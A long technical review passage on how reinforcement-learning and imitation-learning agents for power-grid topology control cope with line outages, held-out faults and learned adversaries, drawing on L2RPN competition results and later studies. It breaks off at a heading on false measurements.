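An agent can survive the loss of a line in two ways. In preventive control, it arranges the grid beforehand so that no other line overloads when the line fails. In corrective control, it lets the overload happen and clears it before the overloaded line disconnects. The competition score does not show which of the two an agent used.

An agent that acts only after an outage has little time to correct a mistake. The text of the CodaLab page gives two steps as the time a line could stay above its limit before disconnecting, but the page's parameter list gives three. After changing a substation, an agent had to wait three steps before changing it again, so if the first change was wrong, it would usually have to find a remedy elsewhere before the line disconnected. If the outage pushed another line above twice its limit, the agent had no time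 to respond.

Omnes and colleagues devised a measure of preventive control, which they call the N-1 reward. At each step they simulate the loss of each of the $n=10$ attackable lines in turn. The stability score $S_i$ is 1 if no other line overloads and 0 otherwise. They then sort the scores from worst to best, so that $S_{(1)}$ is the lowest, and add them up with weights that fall quickly:

$$R_t=\sum_{j=1}^{n}w_j\,S_{(j),t},\qquad w_j=\exp\left(-\lambda\,\frac{j-1}{n-1}\right).$$

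The constant $\lambda$ controls how much the worst cases count. With $\lambda=0$, all lines would count equally, and with a very large $\lambda$, only the worst would count. Omnes and colleagues chose a value that puts 95% of the weight on the worst 20% of lines, which is two of the ten. This makes the measure very strict. The formula gives the full reward to a grid that could withstand the loss of any of the ten lines. If one line's loss would cause an overload, the reward drops to about 22% of the maximum. With two such lines it is 5%, and with three about 1%.

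They ran the agents through the 24 test weeks with the opponent switched off and calculated this reward at every step. Baidu's winning agent scored clearly higher than the others at all times of the week and had the highest average in almost every scenario. For each of the ten lines, an outage was also less likely to cause an overload under Baidu's agent than under the reconnection baseline. The agent was therefore prepared for the loss of any line on the list, but the measurements do not cover the other 49 lines.

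Marot and colleagues report that the agent's training reward was the time it survived, so it had no explicit incentive to use preventive control. This behaviour seems to have emerged because a prepared grid lasts longer under attack, and it is the strongest evidence in favour of adversarial training in these results.

But the same opponent did not have this effect on every agent. Huawei's and State Grid's agents scored about the same as the reconnection baseline, apart from some nights when Huawei's did better. Omnes and colleagues found this disappointing given how well both had done in the competition. The zenghsh3 agent did slightly worse than all the others, including the baseline, in almost every scenario. It may have used up spare capacity to relieve present overloads, as an agent trained without outages has reason to do.

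Omnes and colleagues suspect that the Huawei and State Grid agents relied on corrective control. Their measure can't confirm this because it records overloads before the agent can act. The weights may also hide some preparation. An agent that reduced the number of dangerous lines from six to three would make the grid much safer, but its reward would rise only from almost nothing to about 1% of the maximum. A plain count of dangerous lines would show this progress, but Omnes and colleagues report overload probabilities for individual lines only for the winner and the reconnection baseline.

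The N-1 reward also depended heavily on demand and fell when demand was high. In several difficult weeks, no agent kept the grid prepared for long. An agent that prepares well on average may therefore be unprepared during the hours when an outage would do the most damage.

How well an agent handles an unseen outage could depend on whether it prepares for outages or corrects overloads after they occur. Spare capacity may help no matter which line fails, whereas a corrective action has to suit the particular overload. But an agent could make the ten attackable lines safe to lose by moving power onto lines that the opponent never attacked, leaving the grid more exposed to their failure. Omnes and colleagues suggest a larger set of attackable lines for future work.

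### Later results under the same opponent

The 2020 test remained in use after the competition. PowRL, an agent built by Chauhan and colleagues, uses only topology actions, chosen from a list of 240, and hands control to its trained policy when a line's loading passes a safety threshold. It scored 61.48 on the hidden test weeks and Baidu's agent scored 61.05, a difference too small to show which is better. Each completed 16 of the 24 weeks. In the original competition, there were nine weeks that no agent completed, so Baidu's agent could have completed at most 15 then and must have completed at least one more when it ran again.

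Chauhan and colleagues tested the agents on another 24 weeks, which the organisers supplied with the starting kit. They say the two sets come from a similar statistical distribution.

| Agent | Hidden test weeks | Starting-kit weeks |
|---|---|---|
| PowRL | 61.48 | 59.69 |
| Baidu | 61.05 | 61.06 |
| Huawei | 52.42 | 3.96 |
| State Grid of China | 45.00 | 53.96 |
| Expert rules | 22.53 | 51.44 |

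Two agents scored almost the same on both sets. Huawei's agent did much worse on the starting-kit weeks, completing none of them. Chauhan and colleagues attribute a similar weakness on the WCCI scenarios to overfitting, but that explanation is doubtful here because Huawei's team had the starting-kit weeks during development, and an agent tuned too closely to known scenarios should have done well on them. A software fault or a difference in versions could also explain the failure. Chauhan and colleagues report that the published code for another agent, State Grid's, appeared to be broken.

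The expert rules scored more than twice as high on the starting-kit weeks as on the other set. Either those weeks suited the rules unusually well, or the two sets differ more than the description suggests. An agent's result on one set of 24 weeks can therefore be a poor guide to its result on another, even with the same grid and similar attacks.

Researchers still use the 2020 setting. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2025), which combines a language model with reinforcement learning, includes it among its benchmarks, along with the 2022 competition. A new high score in the 2020 setting would still measure how well an agent handles outages it saw in training.

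### Up to three lines at a time

The 2022 competition moved to the full grid of 118 substations, and the 2023 edition repeated its task. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2022) describes a grid with 186 lines, 62 generators and seven batteries, where fossil fuels supply less than 3% of the electricity. Participants received 32 years of scenarios for training.

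The opponent on this grid is more demanding than the one from 2020. *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) describes a grid split into three areas, where the opponent can disconnect up to three lines in one step, at most one per area. The agent can also act in all three areas, changing up to three lines and three substations per step.

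When several lines can fail together, an agent has many more possible outages to practise. If each of the three areas had ten attackable lines, the opponent could produce 30 single outages, 300 pairs and 1,000 triples. An agent could train on every line many times and still meet an unfamiliar combination in the test. In 2020, using the same opponent in training and testing nearly guaranteed that each outage would be familiar, but it no longer does.

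Scores on the 2022 test remain well below the 80 points an agent would get for completing every scenario. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) gives the following results for agents that switch substations, with median survival time out of 2,016 steps.

| Agent | Mean score | Median survival time |
|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing | 0.00 | 229 |
| Greedy search | 37.91 | 1,014 |
| Senior | 37.13 | 988 |
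| TopoAgent | 41.26 | 1,232 |

Lehna and colleagues sorted the failures of two agents, Senior and TopoAgent, into clusters. TopoAgent typically lasts a little over four of the seven days. Senior, which uses a trained policy, does no better than an untrained greedy search. The standard deviations are between 3 and 4.5 points, so neither TopoAgent's lead nor the small gap between Senior and the greedy search is large compared with the variation.

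Dogoulis and Cordy tested newer agents on the 118-substation grid with the three-area opponent. A standard learned policy, trained with a common algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), survived 113 of 2,017 steps on average, or about nine and a half hours. Their own agent predicts how much each action would reduce the risk of overload and uses the prediction to narrow the policy's choices. It survived 435 steps. The best result was 718 steps, or about two and a half days, from an agent adapted from the winner of L2RPN's 2023 IDF AI challenge to use only its topology actions.

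These averages come from only five test episodes. Dogoulis and Cordy's agent also takes one action at a time, although the grid's rules allow several, and they think this explains part of its shortfall. On the 36-substation grid without an opponent, the same PPO method lasted 1,391 steps. The attacks may not account for all of the difference, because the larger grid also has more actions to choose from and more variable generation.

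*Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of an opponent, because it compares agents on the same small grids with and without an opponent's attacks. On the 14-substation grid without attacks, a single learned agent performed about as well as two rule-based ones. With attacks, its performance fell sharply, to well below that of the rule-based agents, which also did poorly. The learned agents were apparently trained separately in each setting, since the researchers left two other designs out of the hardest setting to avoid the extra training. If so, training against the opponent was not enough to make the agent robust. Some of the attacks may have been impossible to survive, as the organisers of the 2019 competition had feared for this grid, but that would not explain why the learned agent did worse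 than the rule-based ones.

The highest survival figures among the recent results come from the 14-substation grid, in tests for which the researchers describe no line attacks. The agent built by Dogoulis and Cordy completed all five of its week-long test episodes there. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, report that an agent based on AlphaZero survived 98.43% of the steps in 28-day scenarios. This figure averages the best performance reached during each of four training runs, so it is likely to be higher than an agent chosen before the test would achieve. These results show that agents can manage ordinary congestion on a small grid almost perfectly, but they are not a basis for estimating how often the same agents would survive the loss of a line.

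## Line outages absent from training

Only one published study appears to withhold particular line outages from a topology agent's training and then test the agent on them. De Jong and colleagues, who also used the 14-substation grid, describe their study as the first of its kind for topology control. Their agents learn by imitation rather than reinforcement. A search-based expert runs the grid, and a neural network learns to predict the action the expert would choose. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about the reinforcement-learned agents of the competitions, but there seems to be no closer evidence.

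### The training outages and the two held back

Substations 0 to 4 are on the grid's high-voltage side, and the other nine are on the low-voltage side. Five of the 20 lines represent the transformers that connect the two sides.

The choice of outages comes from an earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2024). They took single lines out of service for whole days and let the greedy expert run the grid. The expert completed about 95% or more of days with a high-voltage line out, and between 68% and 97% with a transformer out. For most of the low-voltage lines, losing just that line made the expert fail almost every day.

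The researchers chose lines 0, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 12 for training because the expert performed well without them, and held back lines 1 and 3 for the test. Judging by the expert's record, both held-out lines are on the high-voltage side, like five of the six training lines, so the test covers new outages in a part of the grid already represented in training. Holding back the transformers would have made the test harder, because the greedy expert used quite different actions when one of them was out.

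The training set has 196,477 examples, which record the N-1 expert's choices on the intact grid and the greedy expert's choices when a line is out. The N-1 expert looks for a topology that could withstand a line failure. The set excludes every day on which the expert failed, as well as the moments when no line was above 97% of its limit and the expert automatically did nothing. The training and test sets use different scenarios, so the test examples also have new demand and generation.

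### Why the type of network matters

De Jong and colleagues compared three types of neural network. The plain one, a fully connected network, takes the grid's state as a list of numbers in which every plant, load and line end has a fixed position. When a line is out, the numbers for its two ends become zero. The training outages covered six lines. Losing line 1 or line 3 puts zeros where the training examples normally had measurements, so the network has had little chance to learn what zeros there mean.

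The other two are graph networks, which treat each plant, load and line end as a node and pass information between connected nodes. They use the same weights at every node, so what they learn about a missing line in one place can carry over to another. In the better of the two, each round of calculation updates the description $h_u$ of object $u$ as follows:

$$h_u^{(k+1)}=\sigma\Big(W_{\text{self}}h_u^{(k)}+W_{\text{same}}\sum_{v\in \text{same}(u)}h_v^{(k)}+W_{\text{other}}\sum_{v\in \text{other}(u)}h_v^{(k)}+W_{\text{line}}h_{u'}^{(k)}+b\Big).$$

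The sums run over the objects on the same busbar as $u$ and those on the other busbar of its substation. If $u$ is one end of a line, $u'$ is the other end. Training sets the weights $W$ and the constant $b$ separately for each round, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. After eight rounds, the network gives a score between 0 and 1 for moving each object to the other busbar, and the program takes the permitted action nearest to those scores.

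The simpler graph network has no term for the other busbar and treats all its connections alike. It therefore has no direct information about the objects that $u$ would join if it moved, which makes it harder to decide whether to move $u$.

The table shows how often each network chose the expert's action and how many days it completed when it ran the grid without help. For agreement with the expert, the familiar cases include the intact grid as well as the six training outages.

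| Network | Agreement, familiar cases | Agreement, held-out outages | Days completed, training outages | Days completed, held-out outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.6% | 34.7% | 86.3% | 83.7% |
| Simpler graph | 73.0% | 61.1% | 85.3% | 86.1% |
| Better graph | 78.5% | 65.1% | 87.8% | 88.0% |

The plain network agreed with the expert more often than the simpler graph network in familiar cases, but less often on the held-out outages. Its agreement fell by 42 points on those outages, compared with 12 points for the simpler graph network.

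The days completed barely changed, with the plain network losing 2.6 points and both graph networks gaining slightly. The plain network is hardly brittle by this measure, although it is very brittle when judged by agreement.

### Why survival changed less than agreement

Disagreeing with the expert is often harmless. If two substation changes would both clear an overload, the expert picks the one with the slightly lower line loading, and a network that picks the other is marked wrong. De Jong and colleagues found signs of this in 2,500 examples from familiar cases. A graph network agreed with the expert 93% of the time when the most similar example had the same expert action, but only 44% of the time when it had a different one. The researchers also suggest that a few difficult days produce a large share of the unusual situations, so many disagreements may affect only a few days.

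The two tests also differ in how much of the time a line is out. Every held-out example used to measure agreement has line 1 or line 3 out. In the test of days completed, an opponent disconnects a line chosen at random from the list for four hours, twice a day, so the grid is intact for the other 16 hours unless an overload removes a line. The agents also do nothing while every line is below 97% of its limit, whatever action their network would have proposed.

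In the training examples, a line was out all day, so sudden outages were new to the networks even when the lines were familiar. In the 2024 paper, the plain network completed 97.7% of days when line 2 was out all day and 88.2% when line 6 was. The network completed 86.3% when the opponent chose among all six lines.

The held-out outages were also easier. Controllers that had learned nothing from either set did better on them.

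| Controller | Days completed, training outages | Days completed, held-out outages |
|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing | 46.6% | 54.2% |
| Greedy expert | 81.8% | 86.3% |
| N-1 expert | 92.4% | 93.1% |

The plain network was 4.5 points ahead of the greedy expert on the training outages but 2.6 points behind it on the held-out ones. The better graph network's lead over the greedy expert shrank from 6.0 points to 1.7. The raw figures hardly show these losses. Both networks lost less relative to the N-1 expert, with the plain network losing about three points and the better graph network less than half a point.

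### The cost of unfamiliarity

For a more direct comparison, De Jong and colleagues trained five copies of the better graph network on examples of the held-out outages, with line 1 or line 3 out. These copies matched the expert 80.7% of the time on those outages and completed 92.7% of days without help, compared with 65.1% and 88.0% for the networks that had never trained on them.

The formula for separating difficulty from brittleness now gives, in percentage points,

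$$\underbrace{87.8-88.0}_{\text{observed gap}\;\approx\;-0.3}=\underbrace{(87.8-92.7)}_{\text{difficulty}\;\approx\;-5.0}+\underbrace{(92.7-88.0)}_{\text{brittleness}\;\approx\;4.7}.$$

The labels use the unrounded results. The held-out outages were about five points easier, but unfamiliarity raised the failure rate by 4.7 points, so the two effects almost cancelled. The network that had not trained on these outages failed on 12.0% of days, compared with 7.3% for the network trained on them, so training on them would have prevented about two in every five failures.

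This comparison is inexact. A strict one needs a network trained on both sets of outages, but the five copies seem to have trained only on the held-out outages, with 41,788 examples instead of 196,477. Specialising in two outages may have helped them, but they had less data and apparently no examples of the intact grid, which they had to run for most of each test day. The researchers call the copies an estimate of the upper bound on generalisation, but a network trained on all the data might do better. They did not train a plain network on the held-out outages, so it is unknown how much unfamiliarity worsens that type's performance.

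The researchers also tested agents that combine a network with simulation. The verified agent simulates each proposed action and does nothing if the action would push line loadings past the limit. The hybrid agents do the same, but hand over to one of the two experts as soon as a line exceeds its limit. The N-1 hybrid hands over to the greedy expert during an outage, because the N-1 expert works only on an intact grid. The table gives the share of days on which the better graph network failed under the held-out outages.

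| Help from simulation | Not trained on these outages | Trained on these outages | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 7.3% | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| Verified | 8.5% | 5.0% | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Greedy hybrid | 5.3% | 2.2% | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| N-1 hybrid | 4.6% | 1.5% | 3.1 | 3.1 |

With the strongest help, the difference in failure rates falls from 4.7 percentage points to 3.1, but the network not trained on these outages now fails three times as often as the one that was. The help removes about 80% of the trained network's failures but only 62% of the other network's. One possible reason is that the hybrids call the expert only after a line exceeds its limit. When a line is at 97% to 100% of its limit, the network still chooses the action, and after an unfamiliar outage it may choose a topology from which a one-step search cannot recover. De Jong and colleagues did not test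 this explanation.

Each figure is an average over five runs. The results vary little enough between runs that performance is clearly worse on unfamiliar outages at every level of help, but it is less certain that the gap narrows from 4.7 to 3.1 points.

Simulation also makes the type of network less important. Under the held-out outages, the better graph network's lead over the plain one in days completed was 4.3 percentage points without simulation and 0.9 points with the N-1 hybrid. The plain network's greedy hybrid completed 93.2% of days, compared with 86.3% for the greedy expert alone. A network can therefore be useful on an outage it has not practised, even when its actions differ from the expert's about two-thirds of the time.

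### Agents trained by reinforcement

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have held out particular lines in this way for a topology agent trained by reinforcement learning, on the 14-substation grid or any larger one. De Jong and colleagues call reinforcement learning a crucial next step. They cite *Learning to run a power network under varying grid topology* (Taha, Poland and colleagues, 2022) but do not count it, or any other earlier work, as a test on unfamiliar network configurations.

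Tests usually withhold scenarios from training, not line outages. Zetto and colleagues reserved 10% of their time series for measuring performance, and Dogoulis and Cordy reserved five episodes in each environment. Their agents faced new patterns of demand and generation, and on the largest grid new sequences of attacks, but neither study excluded any line's outage from training. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) introduced the opponent that de Jong and colleagues adopted. In that study, the opponent could disconnect only the lines between five pairs of substations, chosen to keep the task feasible, and the agents trained under the same outage rules.

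The 4.7-point drop can't be assumed to apply to a reinforcement-learned agent, because it is hard to predict whether such an agent would be more or less brittle than one trained by imitation. An imitating network is trained only on situations that the expert reached on successful days, and a few poor choices can take it outside them. A reinforcement-learned agent is trained on the results of its own mistakes and may learn to recover. But de Jong and colleagues note that reinforcement-learned policies for topology control often settle on doing nothing, because the default topology is usually satisfactory and better ones are rare. Such a policy would get little training in switching under any outage.

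Keeping a line's outage out of training is also harder in reinforcement learning. Even if the opponent never attacks the line, Grid2Op may disconnect it when it overloads during a cascade, and many agents can switch lines off themselves. A researcher would have to log every disconnection of that line and either discard the episodes in which it went out or report how often this happened.

*Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained an agent on a related task, bringing voltages back within limits. Each episode began with the loss of one line, chosen at random from four. At first the agent needed more actions to correct the voltages, which the paper attributes to its lack of experience with outages. After several hundred trials, it needed fewer than two actions in most episodes. The improvement is consistent with unfamiliar outages being harder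 for the agent, but the agent may also have been getting better at voltage control in general. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it didn't exclude any of the four lines' outages from training.

*Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* describes a precaution for larger grids that doesn't depend on which outages were in the training data. On the 118-substation grid, one version of its imitation agent simulates the loss of single lines for each of the ten actions its network ranks highest, then picks the action with the lowest worst-case loading. If every action would leave some line overloaded after a further failure, the agent goes back to minimising the present loading. The check leaves out line 93, whose loss no action can remedy, and a held-out test on this grid would have to leave it out too.

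### Emergency control after unseen faults

Researchers have tested reinforcement-learned agents for emergency voltage control on faults they had not seen in training. After a short circuit, voltage can stay low for several seconds, and a controller may have to disconnect some customers to restore it, which is called load shedding. A team at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that included Qiuhua Huang and Renke Huang built a series of agents for this task, first with deep Q-learning and later with augmented random search. The second method makes random changes to the policy's weights and moves them in the directions that earn the most reward.

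*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems* (Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2020) compares the standard method with a safer version on a grid model with 39 buses, or connection points. The safer version adds a term to the reward for keeping voltages within a safe range. During training, the weight on that term doubles after any violation and halves otherwise. Both agents trained on nine cases. Three had no fault, and the other six each had a fault at bus 4, 15 or 21 that lasted 0.15 or 0.28 seconds.

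Vu and colleagues then tested both agents on a new fault, lasting 0.15 seconds at bus 7. Voltages had to return to 80% of normal within 0.33 seconds of the fault clearing, 90% within 0.5 seconds and 95% within 1.5 seconds. They report that the safer agent restored the voltages and did better than the standard one. But the standard agent had already missed the requirement on the familiar fault at bus 4, so its weaker result at bus 7 is not evidence of brittleness.

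The test is encouraging for the safer agent, but it covers only one fault, at bus 7, which is one of the three buses where the agent could disconnect customers and one of the four where it measured voltage. The test also includes no comparison with an agent trained on faults at that bus. The short circuit cleared by itself and the researchers describe no loss of a line, so the agent faced a new disturbance on an unchanged network. A topology agent that loses a line has to deal with new power flows for hours.

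*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Voltage Stability Control* (2022) reports a larger test, using two test sets with loads and disturbances that were not explicitly part of training. On one set, a conventional load-shedding scheme disconnected 259.4% more load on average than the learned agent. The agent was useful under unfamiliar conditions, but how much better it would have done after training on them is unknown, because the paper compares it with a fixed scheme instead of a second agent trained on those conditions.

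*Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience* (2026) claims that its agent, which restores power to critical customers on a local distribution network, generalises to unseen outages. The method uses meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a policy across many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. According to the paper, the method does not need retraining for each outage. The paper leaves adaptive network topologies to future work, so it is weak evidence that agents that act mainly by changing the topology would also generalise.

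### Several lines out at once

The most extensive test with several lines out of service also uses a distribution network. In *Topology-Aware Reinforcement Learning over Graphs for Resilient Power Distribution Networks*, Jacob, Poddar and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents on a 123-bus network with 22 controllable switches and several local generators. After an outage, the agent opens and closes switches to supply customers by other routes, and disconnects some load if there is too little power.

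The training set contained 10,000 different outages. To create one, the researchers picked one of 25 centres, drew a region of random size around it, and removed

$$k=\max\left(1,\lceil s\,m\rceil\right)$$

lines at random from the $m$ lines in the region, with the severity $s$ drawn between 0 and 0.3. A region of 40 lines with a severity of 0.2, for example, loses eight lines. The tests used three further sets of 100 outages each, none of which was in the training set.

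One graph network used only the grid's physical connections. A second also gave more weight to links between points with similar local network structure. The second network met 68%, 71% and 73% of total demand on the three test sets, compared with 64%, 68% and 69% for the first. It also earned the higher reward in 82% to 87% of outages.

These results show that one reinforcement-learned agent handled new outages better than another. Jacob and colleagues give no matching score on the training outages and train no second agent on the test outages, so readers cannot calculate the generalisation gap or the brittleness. Supplying 70% of demand might even be the best possible result, if the damage had cut off the remaining customers from every power source. The test outages were also probably only moderately unfamiliar, because with 10,000 random training examples, most individual lines had likely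 been out many times and only the combinations were new.

The advantage that de Jong and colleagues found for graph networks with one line missing may shrink when two are missing, depending on how the graph network is designed. *Topology-Aware Graph Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems Optimal Dispatch* (2026) tested agents that control batteries on distribution networks after switching had changed the connections. In most cases, average accuracy stayed close to its level on the original network, about 75% on a 34-bus network and 55% on a 69-bus one. But one type of graph layer, which gathers information from several connections away in a single step, was vulnerable when two connections changed on the same branch. The paper attributes this to the layer's surroundings no longer matching the patterns it had learned.

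No published test on transmission grids appears to cover combinations of two or more line outages that were absent from training. The opponent in the study by de Jong and colleagues waits at least an hour after one outage ends before starting the next, so it never has two lines out at once. The opponent that Dogoulis and Cordy used on the 118-substation grid can disconnect up to three lines at once, but their results do not separate combinations seen in training from new ones.

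A small first test could reuse de Jong and colleagues' eight lines, which form 28 pairs. One agent would train on all eight single outages and half of the pairs, and a second agent would train on all 28. Comparing the two on the remaining 14 pairs would measure how much worse an agent performs when familiar lines are out in an unfamiliar combination. A search would first have to identify any pairs for which no controller could keep the grid running.

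## Attacks chosen to defeat the agent

Researchers have exposed trained grid agents to three kinds of attack. The first disconnects lines at random, as in the competitions. In the second, a learned adversary, which is another trained policy, chooses which line to disconnect and when, so as to hurt a given agent as much as possible. The third leaves the grid untouched and falsifies the measurements the agent receives.

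An attack that disconnects a line changes the power flows, and perhaps no controller could have saved the grid afterwards. False data affects the grid only through what the agent does or fails to do, so if an agent survives a scenario with correct data and fails with false data, the scenario was survivable. Such a failure is only indirect evidence about unseen outages, though, because the attack did not disconnect any line.

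### Two competition winners under attack

The main evidence on learned adversaries comes from *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, in which Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) attacked two competition winners. The WCCI 2020 winner, from the South Korean university KAIST, was built for a competition without an opponent, while Baidu's NeurIPS 2020 winner had trained against one.

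The adversary observes the state of the grid and chooses a line to disconnect. Its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. If $J(\theta,\theta')$ is the agent's expected total reward when the agent's policy has weights $\theta$ and the adversary's has weights $\theta'$, then training the adversary means solving

$$\min_{\theta'} J(\theta,\theta')\quad\text{with }\theta\text{ fixed.}$$

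Each agent ran ten test scenarios of up to 864 steps, or three days, on grids with 36 substations and 59 lines. The adversary could disconnect about a sixth of the lines and attack once every 50 steps. Pan and colleagues compared it with two random opponents that attacked equally often. One chose each line with equal probability, and the other favoured lines that carried more power. The table gives the mean number of steps survived.

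| Attack | Baidu's agent | KAIST agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 864 | 738 |
| Random | 104 | 55 |
| Random, favouring loaded lines | 155 | 44 |
| Learned adversary | 7 | 35 |

The two agents ran in different competition environments, so the columns are not comparable. On the 14-substation grid, the KAIST agent's survival fell from 813 steps to 343 under random attack and to 160 under the learned adversary.

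On the larger grids, random attacks cause most of the damage that the learned adversary does. Baidu's agent lost 857 steps under the learned adversary and 760 under random attacks. The KAIST agent lost 703 and 683 steps, respectively.

One reason is that even the random attacks came almost six times as often as those Baidu's agent had trained against. Fifty steps is a little over four hours, whereas the competition's opponent attacked once a day. With one attack a day, the same agent completed 16 of the 24 competition weeks. Pan and colleagues do not say how long each line stayed out. If each outage lasted four hours, as in the competition, the grid would have been missing a line nearly all the time, and the agent would have had only minutes to return to a safer topology before the next attack.

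The learned adversary's extra effect on Baidu's agent is still large, but it was measured over very short runs. The agent completed all ten scenarios when there were no attacks, so a mean survival of seven steps implies that the first attack usually came within about half an hour of the start. Baidu's agent had stood out for preventive control in the competition, but here it had almost no time to prepare. The result shows how the agent copes when a damaging outage hits the starting topology, but it is a poor guide to how the agent would cope after a day of controlling the grid itself.

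It is also unclear whether the attacked lines were new to the agent. A sixth of the 59 lines is about ten, the same number that the competition's opponent could attack, but Pan and colleagues do not list the lines they used. If they were the same ten, Baidu's agent had practised losing each of them, and only the timing and frequency of the attacks were unfamiliar.

### Weak policies or weak lines

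Pan and colleagues conclude that learned grid controllers are fragile, but the attacks that defeated the agents may have been too severe for any controller.

The researchers took one precaution against this by removing lines from the adversary's list if losing them caused an immediate blackout. But the list could still have included a line whose loss brings down the grid after five steps, whatever the controller does. A grid can also survive losing a line at night but not on a winter evening, and an adversary that chooses when to attack can exploit the difference. The study did not test a search-based controller, or any controller known to be near-optimal, against the same attacks. Doing so would have shown how many of them were survivable.

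It does test whether an adversary trained against one agent can defeat another. This test added Nanyang, which came third at WCCI 2020, and a simple baseline agent trained by deep Q-learning. The table again gives steps survived. These figures use the worst of three runs for each adversary, so they differ from the averages above.

| Adversary trained against | KAIST agent | Nanyang agent | Baseline |
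|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 790 | 451 | 128 |
| KAIST agent | 18 | 98 | 27 |
| Nanyang agent | 118 | 186 | 27 |
| Baseline | 444 | 409 | 25 |

The adversary trained against the KAIST agent did more damage to the Nanyang agent than the adversary trained against Nanyang did. The opposite would be likely if these adversaries had mainly learned the quirks of one policy. Pan and colleagues infer that the adversary has learned which lines are critical, and they warn operators that keeping an agent's code secret is not enough to defend it.

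That inference weakens the case that the agents are brittle. A line that is critical for every agent may be a weak point of the grid, so a blackout after losing it is not necessarily evidence of a flawed policy. If agents do share critical lines, a blackout model also could not treat their failures as independent.

However, some policies withstood attacks better than others. Under the adversary trained against the KAIST agent, the Nanyang agent lasted five times as long as the KAIST agent, although it was much weaker without attacks. Pan and colleagues suggest that Nanyang benefits from combining two agents and taking whichever action is expected to earn more reward. They also judge the KAIST agent more brittle, partly because it earned less reward than Nanyang under the adversary trained against the baseline. Under that adversary, though, the KAIST agent survived longer, for 444 steps compared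 with Nanyang's 409.

The adversary trained against the baseline was the weakest against the two competition agents. The baseline lasted only 128 steps even without attacks, so the adversary probably had little to learn from defeating it.

Pan and colleagues report averages over all attacks, so it is impossible to tell which lines defeated every agent and which defeated only some.

### Training against the adversary

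An ideal defence would train the agent against the worst adversary it could ever face, which means solving

$$\max_{\theta}\min_{\theta'}J(\theta,\theta').$$

Omnes and colleagues point out that an agent robust to the best possible opponent is robust to every other opponent. Pan and colleagues solved an easier problem. They trained a single adversary, froze it, and improved the agent against it. They cite earlier research in which alternately training the agent and adversary was slow and did not make agents more robust.

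They first trained the KAIST agent for 100 epochs (rounds of training) without attacks. They then trained separate copies for another 100 epochs against the learned adversary or one of the random opponents. Starting from random weights instead of a trained agent made learning difficult. The table shows how many steps each version survived in the worst of three tests, for each of three training runs.

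| Further training against | No attack | Random | Random, favouring loaded lines | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Random, favouring loaded lines | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned adversary | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Training against the learned adversary raised survival under its attacks from 46 steps to 333. It also helped against both random opponents, and the agent completed every scenario when there were no attacks. Training against random attacks did not help against the learned adversary. Survival was 24 steps, down from 46, though the difference is small compared with the variation between runs.

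These results come closer to a matched comparison than the first experiment, because they show how the same kind of agent performs under the same adversary with and without practice. The loss of survival time divides into two parts:

$$\underbrace{738-46}_{\text{total loss: }692}=\underbrace{(738-333)}_{\text{remains after practice: }405}+\underbrace{(333-46)}_{\text{removed by practice: }287}.$$

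Retraining against the attacks recovered about two-fifths of the lost time. That part of the original failure was avoidable, so the severity of the attacks does not fully explain it. The other three-fifths may come from attacks that no controller could survive, or the agent may have needed more training. The 287-step gain also includes some general improvement, since the retrained agent lasted 126 steps longer even without attacks. Extra training time probably doesn't explain the gain, because the copies trained against random opponents also had 100 more epochs and gained far less.

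Pan and colleagues cut the line between substations 9 and 10 under both the original and the retrained agent. Under the original agent, another line overloaded one step later, and the grid became unstable by the sixth step and soon blacked out. The retrained agent spread the load better and kept the grid running. The grid may have been in a different topology under each agent when the line was cut, so the retrained agent's success could be due to preparation, a better response or both.

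These results qualify the conclusion of the competition organisers, Omnes and colleagues, that training with their fixed random opponent is an appropriate way to make an agent robust to the loss of a line. Their best evidence was Baidu's agent, but they tested it at only one attack a day. At the faster pace, the agent lasted only 155 steps against random attacks that favoured loaded lines, the closest match to the opponent it had trained with. The protection it had gained did not carry over to much more frequent attacks, whether random or chosen to defeat it.

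The poor results of random training in the second experiment are weaker evidence against the organisers' approach than they seem. Against random attacks, the copy trained on them lasted 102 steps, while the copy trained on the learned adversary lasted 308. An agent should do best under the conditions it has practised, so the first copy had probably not learned all it could from random attacks. A longer run or a different training method might have done better, as Baidu's switch to evolutionary search did in the competition. Pan and colleagues therefore show that training against a learned adversary was more efficient for this agent over 100 epochs, but not that random attacks are useless.

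The retrained agent survived 333 steps against the same adversary it had trained against, which doesn't show that it is safe from a new one. An adversary trained against the improved agent might defeat it by attacking different lines or at different times. Pan and colleagues leave training the agent and adversary in turn to future work.

The gain against random opponents could be the most relevant result for unseen outages. A learned adversary may repeatedly attack a few critical lines, whereas a random opponent spreads its attacks over the whole list. If the adversary did so here, training on the loss of a few lines made the agent better at handling the loss of others. Pan and colleagues do not report how often the adversary attacked each line, so the gain could also come from training on all of them.

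Later work has not settled how well adversarial training generalises. Van der Sar and colleagues confirmed in experiments on the 14-substation grid that agents struggle in current adversarial settings. *Real-Time Resilient Power System Operation*, a 2026 paper on dispatch, presents a learned controller with a defender-attacker design and tests it on 30-bus and 118-bus systems with one, two or three components out. It reports less unserved demand and fewer violations of grid limits than conventional and learned alternatives, but these comparisons do not measure how well the controller generalises to unseen outages.

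### False measurements and topology agents

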